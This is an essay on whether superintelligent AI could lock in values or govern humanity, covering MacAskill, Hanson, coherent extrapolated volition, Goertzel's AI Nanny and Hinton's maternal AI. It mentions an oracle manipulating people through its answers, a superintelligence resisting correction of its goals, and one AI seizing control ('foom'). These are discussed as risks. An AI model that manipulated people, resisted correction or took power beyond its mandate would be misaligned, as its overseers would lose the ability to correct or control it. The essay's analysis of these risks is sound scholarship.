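Rivals would stop mattering if one dictator, country or alliance became far stronger than everyone else. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. MacAskill grants that a world dictator could give up power or think hard about how to use it. But a dictator can avoid anyone who disagrees with him, and the people most likely to seize such a position are also more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Concentrated power wouldn't settle the future by itself,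 but it would leave one person or a small group, probably of bad character, to decide it.

### Who gets the stars

Power might also stop shifting even if no single actor wins. Weak states can hold out against strong ones when defending territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it, a condition international relations scholars call defence-dominance. Castles and trenches each gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, attackers would have no new technology left to discover, so any advantage defenders still held could last indefinitely.

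MacAskill thinks early choices could plausibly settle the long-run order in space. If nobody can profitably conquer a defended star system, whoever gets to a system first can keep it. Owners could still sell or give systems away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed scheme for sharing out the stars could go wrong if its principles were mistaken.

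Settlement of other star systems could happen sooner than it sounds. According to MacAskill, the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival, along with radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

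This could happen without anyone wanting lock-in, which makes it a different worry from the immortal Stalin. Ordinary property rights would be enough, provided that owners lived for ever or left their systems to chosen heirs. But the argument depends on a prediction about weapons that nobody can test. It also shows only that ownership would be fixed, since an owner who changed her mind about how to live could still remake a million worlds.

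A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection might then continue, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution. Defence-dominance is the obvious answer, since selection by force stops when powers can't conquer one another. Without it, the objection seems right unless one power wins outright or the powers bind themselves by a treaty that AI systems enforce.

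### Lock-in escape velocity

No government today could make itself last a million years, but one that secured power for a short time might be able to keep extending it until it became permanent. Suppose that a world government's leaders can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years. They could use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government could also expand what it controls. It might at first agree only to a few minimal moral rules, then gradually extend them until they covered most of life.

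The argument depends on how fast the risk of collapse falls. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the risk in the first period, *r*<sub>2</sub> the risk in the second, and so on, a regime's chance of surviving *n* periods is

P(survival) = (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *r*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The risks in this table are invented for illustration, and all three regimes start with a 10% risk of collapse.

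| Risk of collapse in each period | Chance of surviving 10 periods | Chance of surviving 100 periods | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | None |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the period) | 74% | 59% | None |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The first regime illustrates the wash-out objection, because a constant risk makes eventual collapse certain. The second regime is also certain to collapse eventually, even though its risk keeps falling. The third regime faces almost all its danger early on, and if it survives the first few periods it will very probably last for ever. A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if its risks shrink so quickly that their total over infinitely many periods is finite.

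Lasting for millions of years is easier. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before, so seventeen periods starting with a decade cover about 1.3 million years. A regime with a constant 10% risk of falling in each period would have about a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. A regime that did so would almost certainly still fall eventually, but it would have lasted long enough to count as lock-in as the term is used here.

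If escape velocity is possible, the decisive choices could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have made such a choice. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for about 250 years. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built AI institutions on those values, the founders would have steered the very long-run future. But many other constitutions have failed in that time, and nobody in 1787 could have known which would survive, so the example is weaker evidence that anyone could predict the effects of an early choice than that such a choice could last.

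### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average, so a fall means less uncertainty about how good the future will be. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worthless or wonderful. If the odds had moved to about 79 to 21 by 2100, in either direction, the variance would have fallen by a third. The expected fall would also be a third if there were a one in three chance that this century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing. MacAskill's estimate of a third fits either case, so it's compatible with a future that stays mostly open. The estimate is his judgement, and there is no record of past civilisations to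 check it against.

The estimate rests partly on how soon he expects AGI. When he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI (on one definition) a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years at "over 1 in 3". People might then have to make decisions too fast for careful thought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, which would have lasted 31 hours and left President Kennedy 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

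The estimate also assumes that some people will try to control the future once they can. MacAskill points to how often rulers have tried to wipe out rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass.

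These cases are good evidence that people in power want to decide which values last, but mixed evidence that they succeed. The Cathars never came back, while Mary's restoration of Catholicism barely outlived her. Destroying a set of values seems to have been easier than keeping one in power, so the most lasting effect of early choices may be to remove options.

MacAskill adds that rulers would have respectable reasons to begin entrenching their regimes. New weapons, such as engineered diseases that almost anyone could make, would justify widespread surveillance for a while, which would also protect the government. Longer lives would add a selfish reason, since a ruler who expected to live for thousands of years could hope to stay in power that long. And people who sincerely value democracy might think it reckless to leave a later fascist takeover possible.

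### Hanson's doubts

MacAskill made an earlier case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares society to molten glass that people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from plasticity to rigidity.

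The economist Robin Hanson criticised the last of these on different grounds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks the book confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any change. In the other, many powers compete in a stable world until the fittest values become the most common. The distinction matters because if competition would lead to the same values wherever it started, the future might be settled, but not by our early choices. MacAskill replies in the book that cultural evolution depends heavily on accidents, and that a culture which gets ahead tends to entrench itself.

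On the first process, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't ensure that a power will win or that its values will stay the same. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, but their values often change. Software can also last for ever, but in practice it decays. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument needs "foom", a scenario in which one AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity and takes over. He considers foom unlikely.

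Hanson is right about immortality, but the stronger case for stable AI institutions rests on stored reference copies, frequent resets and votes among many systems, which bacteria and city councils lack. MacAskill's later essay also depends less on foom than the book did, because a coalition of countries could become dominant, rival powers could sign treaties that AI systems enforce, and space could be divided among many owners. It still relies on an intelligence explosion to turn small leads into large ones, so anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about very rapid AI progress should lower the estimate of a third.

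Hanson argued in 2018 that AI gives people no special reason to worry about changing values, except that it may speed change up. In his view, AI systems could in principle hold any values, but at first they would work in or near roles that humans once filled. The reply is that human biology strongly inclines people towards certain values, and an AI need not have the same inclination. This disagreement is about whether later values will be strange, and it leaves open whether they will ever stop changing.

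Hanson's evidence about decay is a more serious problem for escape velocity. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he explains that programmers keep adding features to software and adapting it to new hardware, mostly haphazardly. Once-separate parts come to depend on one another, each change takes more work than the last, and eventually someone rewrites the program from scratch. Legal systems also grow more tangled with age. Older firms grow more slowly, although their yearly risk of dying doesn't seem to rise. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which indicates that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

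A permanent order can reach escape velocity only if its risk of collapse falls quickly. On Hanson's evidence, that risk stays level for firms and rises for states. None of the large human institutions he describes shows the steep fall required, so the historical evidence supports his view.

A system can decay without its purpose changing, as when a company replaces its old payroll program with a new one that pays the same people the same wages. Superintelligent engineers might likewise rebuild an institution every century and check each version against the founders' stored instructions. But each rebuild could introduce a mistake or give someone a chance to seize power, and a world government with many interdependent parts might fail all at once. Decay therefore makes a permanent order less likely, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

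Hanson also expects that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, but that is hundreds of times longer than lock-in requires.

In more recent posts he seems less sure that a world order would collapse. He still says in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* that a world government run like today's governments probably wouldn't last long. But he thinks futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets pick the policies that best serve agreed goals, could govern far more competently. A world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents content might be good at stopping rivals from arising, even as its culture drifted towards extinction. Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that weak government may be a big reason why societies have competed and adapted so much.

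Hanson thus doubts that a world government would last largely because he doubts it would be competent. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked whether superintelligent AI would also adopt highly effective forms of government. If it would, Hanson's reasoning supports part of MacAskill's case. It also suggests that an order could become entrenched without fixing its people's values, since in Hanson's example the government lasts while the culture keeps drifting.

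### Evidence from today's chatbots

All of this concerns machines that don't exist yet, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for an early form of lock-in among people who use current language models. Developers train these models on what people write and prefer. The models' answers then influence people's opinions, which feed into the next round of training. The researchers suspected that this loop makes people's opinions more alike and more confidently held, even when they're wrong.

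In one mathematical model, an AI adviser and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Every round, each of them takes a noisy measurement. The users report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and broadcasts the result, and the users adjust their beliefs in response. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. In the next round, the AI learns from these overconfident beliefs.

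Whether the group finds the truth depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and users give the AI's belief a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>, the total weight of an old belief is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> each time it travels from the AI to the users and back. If this factor is below 1, old beliefs fade and the group finds the truth. If it is above 1, old beliefs gain weight exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate. Random errors in the first few measurements then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. In simulations, the group settled on the truth when the factor was 0.9, and on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

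The researchers next replaced the equations with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Another copy of the model played a trusted authority that learned its views from the group. The agents debated four topics taken from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinion gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the run about the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, views began in two camps, with an average near the middle, and ended tightly bunched at around 0.9. But the agents received no new evidence about the world, and the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can work, but gives little evidence of how often real people are caught in it.

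To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and measured how widely the ideas were spread across it, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The diversity of these value-laden ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo.

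They also tested whether diversity began to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, they found a statistically significant downward bend at all three switches they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between users, among other things. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't (*p* = 0.07).

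The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. The study measured the ideas in people's messages, and a new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. The study also can't show that training on users' opinions caused the drops.

The study provides very little evidence about whether an order could last for millions of years. It covers about a year, and its users could log off, read a newspaper or argue with a friend, none of which the mathematical model includes. A false belief that is permanent in the model could end in real life as soon as people trusted the AI less. The study is more relevant to what might happen before lock-in. If widely used AI systems narrowed the range of opinions while people were setting up long-lasting institutions, those institutions could preserve views that nobody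 had chosen to make permanent.

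## How could a superintelligence govern for human benefit?

Under benign control, a superintelligence holds final power and uses it for the good of people. Its builders would have to tell it what that good is, or give it a way to find out. They might get only one attempt, since a machine that nobody could overrule might keep its first goals for as long as any of the regimes described above could last.

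### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

A superintelligence need not govern. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. Both leave final power, at least formally, with whoever asks the questions or gives the commands. Benign control requires a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range goals and acts without waiting for orders.

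An oracle with a hidden agenda might word its answers to manipulate people into serving it. One remedy is to ask several oracles with different code the same question. In Bostrom's comparison, a genie could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and there would be little protection against the operator using it foolishly. A genie or a sovereign could describe its plan before acting, and a sovereign might also need its sponsors' approval.

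There is little difference between genies and sovereigns, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the book. A genie ordered to prevent all wars until further notice would have a standing mandate much like a sovereign's. A cabinet that always followed its oracle's advice would be close to a formality. The practical difference is whether people could still ignore the advice or cancel the order.

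### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, made a well-known proposal for a sovereign's goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

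Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agree. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

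Yudkowsky says the AI should be cautious when an extrapolated wish is unpredictable ("spread"), contradicts itself ("muddle") or would be hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). These problems should weaken the case for doing something new much faster than they weaken a warning. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

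He meant CEV only as a starting point. The AI would work out what system humanity would want in its place, which might be another superintelligence, a legislature or nothing at all. He changed his plans for the starting point two days after writing them, because he had come to fear that rules requiring broad agreement would make the first system too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the project before the AI took irreversible control, but never steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Once the AI was in control, protest alone wouldn't overrule it, because it would weigh people's present decisions against what they would want on reflection. The AI should change a rule now if people would regret it later. He expected ordinary voting to take over gradually as people became wise enough to vote for what they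 would want on reflection.

Bostrom sees room for moral growth as an advantage of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since the AI would follow the views people would hold if they overcame their present faults. *Superintelligence* also considers "moral rightness", a goal under which the AI would work out what is morally right and do it. The AI would then not need to reconcile billions of people's wishes, but this approach works only if there are moral truths to find, and people might hate them.

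### A nanny, a guardian and a constitution

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that plans like Yudkowsky's would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more limited machine to keep the world under control while people worked out what they wanted from superintelligence. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, covers both a temporary delay and a permanent one. (The "singularity" is the point at which dramatically superhuman AI transforms the world.)

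The AI in the 2011 essay would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its designers would give it goals such as ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking any technology that threatened its work. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

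The name "nanny" doesn't quite fit, because the system would hand its power to another machine rather than leave people to look after themselves. Goertzel hoped people would use the time before the handover to learn how to build a good successor.

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building a fully "friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this objection by arguing that the Nanny wouldn't radically modify itself, so its designers wouldn't have to prove that its goals would survive repeated redesign. That removes one hard problem, but the Nanny would still have to predict what a large majority of people would oppose if they knew the facts, which is a simple form of the extrapolation that makes CEV so difficult.

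A guardian would do less than the Nanny. It would prevent catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered plague, and leave taxes, schools and borders to people. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is a narrower version that blocks only rival superintelligences. Yudkowsky's reasoning about caution gives some support to such designs, because people need less agreement to rule out a disaster than to choose a future. A guardian would still need great power. To stop every secret weapons laboratory, it would have to be able to see inside every building that might contain one.

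People could also write a constitution and have an AI enforce it. This is the design closest to existing government, but its authors would have to put everything important into the text. Yudkowsky explains the difficulty with a simplified formula. Suppose that what people care about is the sum of 245 separate things:

U(*x*) = U<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + U<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + U<sub>245</sub>(*x*)

The drafters write ten articles, which roughly capture the first ten of the 245 terms. An AI that maximised those ten would have no reason to protect the other 235. Liberty is the eleventh term, so the AI might lock everyone indoors to keep them safe.

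This objection is strongest if the articles are goals for the AI to maximise. A constitution could instead mainly limit what the AI may do, as most bills of rights limit governments, and then a forgotten value would merely go unprotected. The constitution could still age badly. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence to raise the question of how they could have avoided dooming later generations to their mistakes. People today who wrote "liberal democratic values" into an AI might likewise want to adjust their definition after further thought, and for that they would need an amendment procedure and an AI that respected it.

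### Hinton's mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said that keeping superintelligent systems submissive wouldn't work because they would find ways around it. He chose motherhood as the model because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

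Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct, according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. He repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that he wants AI systems to care more about us than about themselves, and that he thinks only such systems could protect us from rogue ones.

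A baby controls its mother only in a weak sense. Crying brings food, but the baby has no say in where the family lives. The comparison therefore gives us more reason to hope that a much cleverer being could be kind to us than that we could direct it. A mother also usually puts her own child first, so if rival countries each trained a superintelligence to care for their own citizens as a mother would, those superintelligences might go to war with each other.

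Boran (2026) quotes Hinton's remark that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother", and calls for governance and accountability instead. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told Egan that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment company, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI.

| Design | Who sets its goals | How far its power reaches | Can people amend or dismiss it? | If its goals are slightly wrong |
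|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Humanity's extrapolated wishes, found by a method that programmers choose | As far as those wishes agree | Programmers can stop it before launch; afterwards, only people's extrapolated wishes can replace it | It may fix the fault when it redesigns itself, unless the fault also spoils the redesign. |
| AI Nanny | Its designers | Worldwide, for up to 200 years | People can argue that it is misreading its goals, but have no vote to remove it | It may end scarcity in a way people hate and treat their complaints as mistaken. |
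| Guardian | Its designers, or the states that commission it | It watches everything but acts only against catastrophes | That depends on the design, though a majority bent on war must not be able to switch it off | It may ban harmless research, or ignore a plague that falls just short of its definition. |
| Constitutional enforcer | The people who write the text | As far as the text allows | Yes, if the text includes a procedure and the AI follows it | It enforces a bad clause until people amend it. |
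| Maternal AI | The developers who train the instinct | Hinton doesn't specify a limit | No | It may be overprotective, or devoted to only some of humanity. |

### May parents design their children?

These designs could lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose doctors can safely choose many of a child's genes. A couple want a daughter who will never get a hereditary disease, will be a brilliant mathematician, and will be so inclined to piety that she is very unlikely ever to leave their religion.

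Under CEV, the AI would estimate what people would think of each request on reflection. Nearly everyone might approve of preventing the disease. Opinions on mathematical talent might still differ widely, in which case the AI would probably leave the choice to the parents. Built-in piety might horrify enough people for the AI to forbid it, since the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The daughter's own wishes wouldn't count at the start, because Yudkowsky begins with the people who already exist. The parents might not hear the reasons for a refusal, because he guessed that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or showed them its reasoning.

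The Nanny would help with the disease, since ending disease is one of its goals. But it might forbid the mathematical talent if it predicted that a generation of brilliant children would build a rival AI. It would have little reason to forbid the piety, which threatens none of its goals. Goertzel's inhibition wouldn't give it a reason even if most people found the idea repellent, because the inhibition applies to the Nanny's actions, not the parents'.

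An AI enforcing a constitution would consult the text. If the drafters had guaranteed religious freedom without thinking of gene editing, the AI would have to decide whether the guarantee protected the daughter from a built-in faith or the parents' right to pass theirs on. It might give the same answer as CEV or the Nanny. But if people disliked the ruling, they could amend the constitution, whereas under the other two systems they couldn't settle the matter by a vote.

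All three would probably allow the parents to prevent the disease. They differ on talent, which the Nanny may treat as a security risk, and on piety, which CEV may forbid but the Nanny would probably permit.

### Combining people's wishes

CEV depends on finding agreement. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge among CEV's main problems, along with the difficulty of building it. If values don't converge, the AI needs a rule for combining conflicting wishes (the aggregation problem), and the choice of rule can decide the result.

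Suppose 100 people still disagree about designing children, even after all the extra knowledge and thought that CEV calls for. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how strongly the members of each group favour each policy.

| Group | People | Ban it | Allow it against disease only | Allow any design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderates | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
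| Libertarians | 35 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If everyone votes for their favourite policy, the ban wins with 40 votes. If people vote on two policies at a time, "disease only" beats the ban by 60 to 40 and beats free design by 65 to 35. If the AI adds up the scores, free design wins with 375 points, against 225 for "disease only" and 120 for the ban.

Each rule reflects a view about fairness. The first leaves out second choices, and the second leaves out how strongly people feel. Adding up the scores gives more influence to people with strong feelings, and assumes that the AI can compare one person's feelings with another's. If the AI instead rescaled the scores so that everyone's favourite counted as 10, "disease only" would win with about 587 points to 433 for free design.

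Yudkowsky rejects simple majority voting. Under his proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. This is closest to adding up the scores, and reasonable people could reject it as unfair.

CEV is supposed to deal with this by also asking how people would want their wishes combined, but combining their answers requires a rule too. Suppose that everyone in the example supports whichever rule gives the result they prefer, just as strongly as they prefer the result. Each rule would then select itself, whether it counts votes for favourites, compares options two at a time or adds up scores, so the programmers' initial choice of rule would still determine the outcome.

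Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen. He thinks different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final system, or might lead to different systems that each endorse themselves. He is willing to accept several such endpoints if all of them are good places to live, and he admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". This is a fair answer if the remaining disagreements are minor, but it is much less reassuring if they concern whether some group has rights at all.

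He considers a case in which 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He won't rule this out with a built-in bill of rights, because he expects that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The Last Judge could refuse to start such a system but could not rewrite it.

Giving each person their own wish would still leave programmers to decide who counts as a person and what happens when two people's wishes conflict. Yudkowsky also worries about infants, whose minds may contain no wish to become adults. An AI that extrapolated only an infant's wishes might turn the infant into something very strange. He prefers to start with a collective decision because humanity could later choose individual rule, whereas a system built only on individual wishes couldn't switch to collective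 rule.

### What such rule could prevent

People might accept these difficulties if the alternative looked worse. Goertzel argues that halting technological progress is impractical, that small groups will be able to do more damage with less money and skill, and that humans will become less able to monitor what everyone is building. He adds that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could safely bring about a good singularity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. If all this is right, a temporary Nanny may be the best option.

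He compares it to government, which he also dislikes. He thinks that armed gangs would rule without governments, and that dangerous enough technology creates a similar need for a more powerful authority.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, especially for weapons that a few people could make in secret. For instance, two hostile states might both prefer to disarm but refuse because neither can check that the other has done so. A superintelligence that could inspect both and stop either from cheating would remove that reason.

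But Goertzel accepts that installing a Nanny would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on the rest. Governments able to cooperate that closely might instead agree to limit the dangerous technologies themselves. To check for cheating, they could use AI systems to inspect laboratories and still decide for themselves what to do with the findings. The need for better monitoring is therefore a stronger argument for AI inspectors than for an AI ruler. The case for a ruler is strongest for attacks that spread too fast for any human authority to respond.

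### Errors and capture

The most serious argument against such rule is that nobody could correct a mistake. Voters can remove an elected government that misjudges what they want, but a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals might resist correction, since changing its goals would stop it from achieving its current ones.

Goertzel would make the AI Nanny open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its instructions. He concedes that it might misunderstand this instruction too, but replies that what matters is whether the Nanny is safer than the alternatives. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has a more thorough safeguard, because the AI looks for future regrets and can replace itself. Both safeguards still rely on a system that may be faulty to recognise its own fault.

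An outside check before the AI takes power could help. A Last Judge, who would review the predicted future and approve or reject it, might notice that it contains no music or that everyone in it is strangely calm. But Yudkowsky points out that Americans from 1800, shown the year 2000, might have been appalled by interracial marriage, and even some abolitionists might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake. A judge could reject a better future because it was unfamiliar, or approve a worse one because nobody alive could recognize its faults.

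The other danger is capture, in which the people who specify the goals rig them in their own favour. In reply, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. An outsider couldn't persuade them to adopt American values, but might persuade them to consult the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, since that is also what they would want an American programmer to do. If all builders did this, they would have less to fight over.

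He would also limit how often programmers can reject a result they dislike and try another design. Three attempts would let them choose among at most three outcomes, giving them at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. However, this measure depends only on the number of outcomes, not on how different they are, so a choice between democracy and slavery counts as only one bit.

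The thought experiment would persuade only builders who worry that their own values may be wrong. It wouldn't persuade Yudkowsky's example, "Dennis", who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. If Dennis controls the company or the army that builds the first superintelligence, he can ignore the advice.

Allowing amendments makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also gives Dennis a second chance to take control of the AI. If a simple majority of governments could rewrite its constitution, he would need to persuade or bribe only that many. Requiring unanimity would stop him, but any one government could then block the repeal of a disastrous clause.

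## Would people under benign control be free, and would their lives have meaning?

People could object to living under a superintelligence with final power even if its designers got its goals right, nobody captured it, and it kept everyone safe, healthy and rich. They might complain that it interferes with them by forbidding things they want to do, that they live at its mercy even when it leaves them alone, or that their efforts no longer matter because it could do everything better.

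A society can give people grounds for one of these complaints without the others, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Does anyone interfere with people? | Are people at another's mercy? | Do their efforts achieve anything useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict elected government without advanced AI | Often | Not much, since voters can remove it | Yes |
| A superintelligence that would step in only to stop a war, and has never had to | No | Yes | Yes, if it leaves the work to people |
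| A democracy whose citizens command obedient superintelligent machines | Rarely | Not much | Hardly |
| A superintelligence that runs everything and enforces detailed rules | Often | Yes | Hardly |

Very capable technology would leave people with little useful to do whoever ruled, even if they governed themselves in a democracy with obedient machines, so this isn't a special objection to benign control. Interference isn't one either, because every government forbids things, and a guardian that only prevented catastrophes might forbid far fewer than a modern state does. The objection that people would live at a machine's mercy is harder to avoid, because under benign control the machine holds final power by definition.

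### A ruler who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only to the extent that no one has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", which he calls freedom as non-domination. Power is arbitrary in his sense when nothing reliably controls how its holder uses it, so even kind or predictable power can be arbitrary. On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard objection to that view: a slave whose master mostly left him alone would count as largely free, and would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side.

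A superintelligence might hold final power for three hundred years and never overrule anyone. It would have taken away nobody's freedom if freedom is the absence of interference, but if freedom is non-domination, its subjects would have been unfree the whole time, because it could have overruled them whenever it liked. The 18th-century writer Joseph Priestley said much the same of Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that a power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

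Since William Paley in 1785, critics have suspected that "non-domination" just means being secure against interference. Pettit replies that people can get that security either from a better master or from limits on their master's power, but that only the limits make them free. The dispute has little practical effect under human rulers, because kings change their minds and die, so a prudent subject would want limits on the king on either view. But a well-built superintelligence might be more dependable than any constitution, and then it would matter a great deal whether people can be free under a ruler who is dependably kind but has unlimited power.

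Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that we shouldn't want even a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that by the same reasoning we should hope there is no God. God could overrule anyone, and nobody could remove him from power or look him in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's everyday test for freedom from domination. People who want God to exist must therefore accept some domination, and Luck thinks they're right to. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A superintelligence could prevent this only if it were able to act against human interests. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as we can be while a dominator is still able to step in for the right reasons.

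Luck compares this to parenthood. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that removing parents' arbitrary power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck admits that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, while a superintelligence's subjects might never become independent of it. Luck accepts Pettit's verdict that the subjects would be less free, and argues only that the loss may be worth it. That depends on the superintelligence intervening only when it should, and he isn't confident that a friendly one would.

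People are not perfectly free now. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already subject people to unaccountable power, because they influence what users think and do while users have little control over them. A superintelligence with a narrow mandate might dominate someone less than the warlord they live under now, though probably for longer.

### Constitutions, exits and dismissal

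Pettit gives an example of interference without domination. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. If she asks for it that evening and Bob refuses, he is following her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. The question is whether any institution could give humanity the same control over a superintelligence's interference that Andrea has over Bob's.

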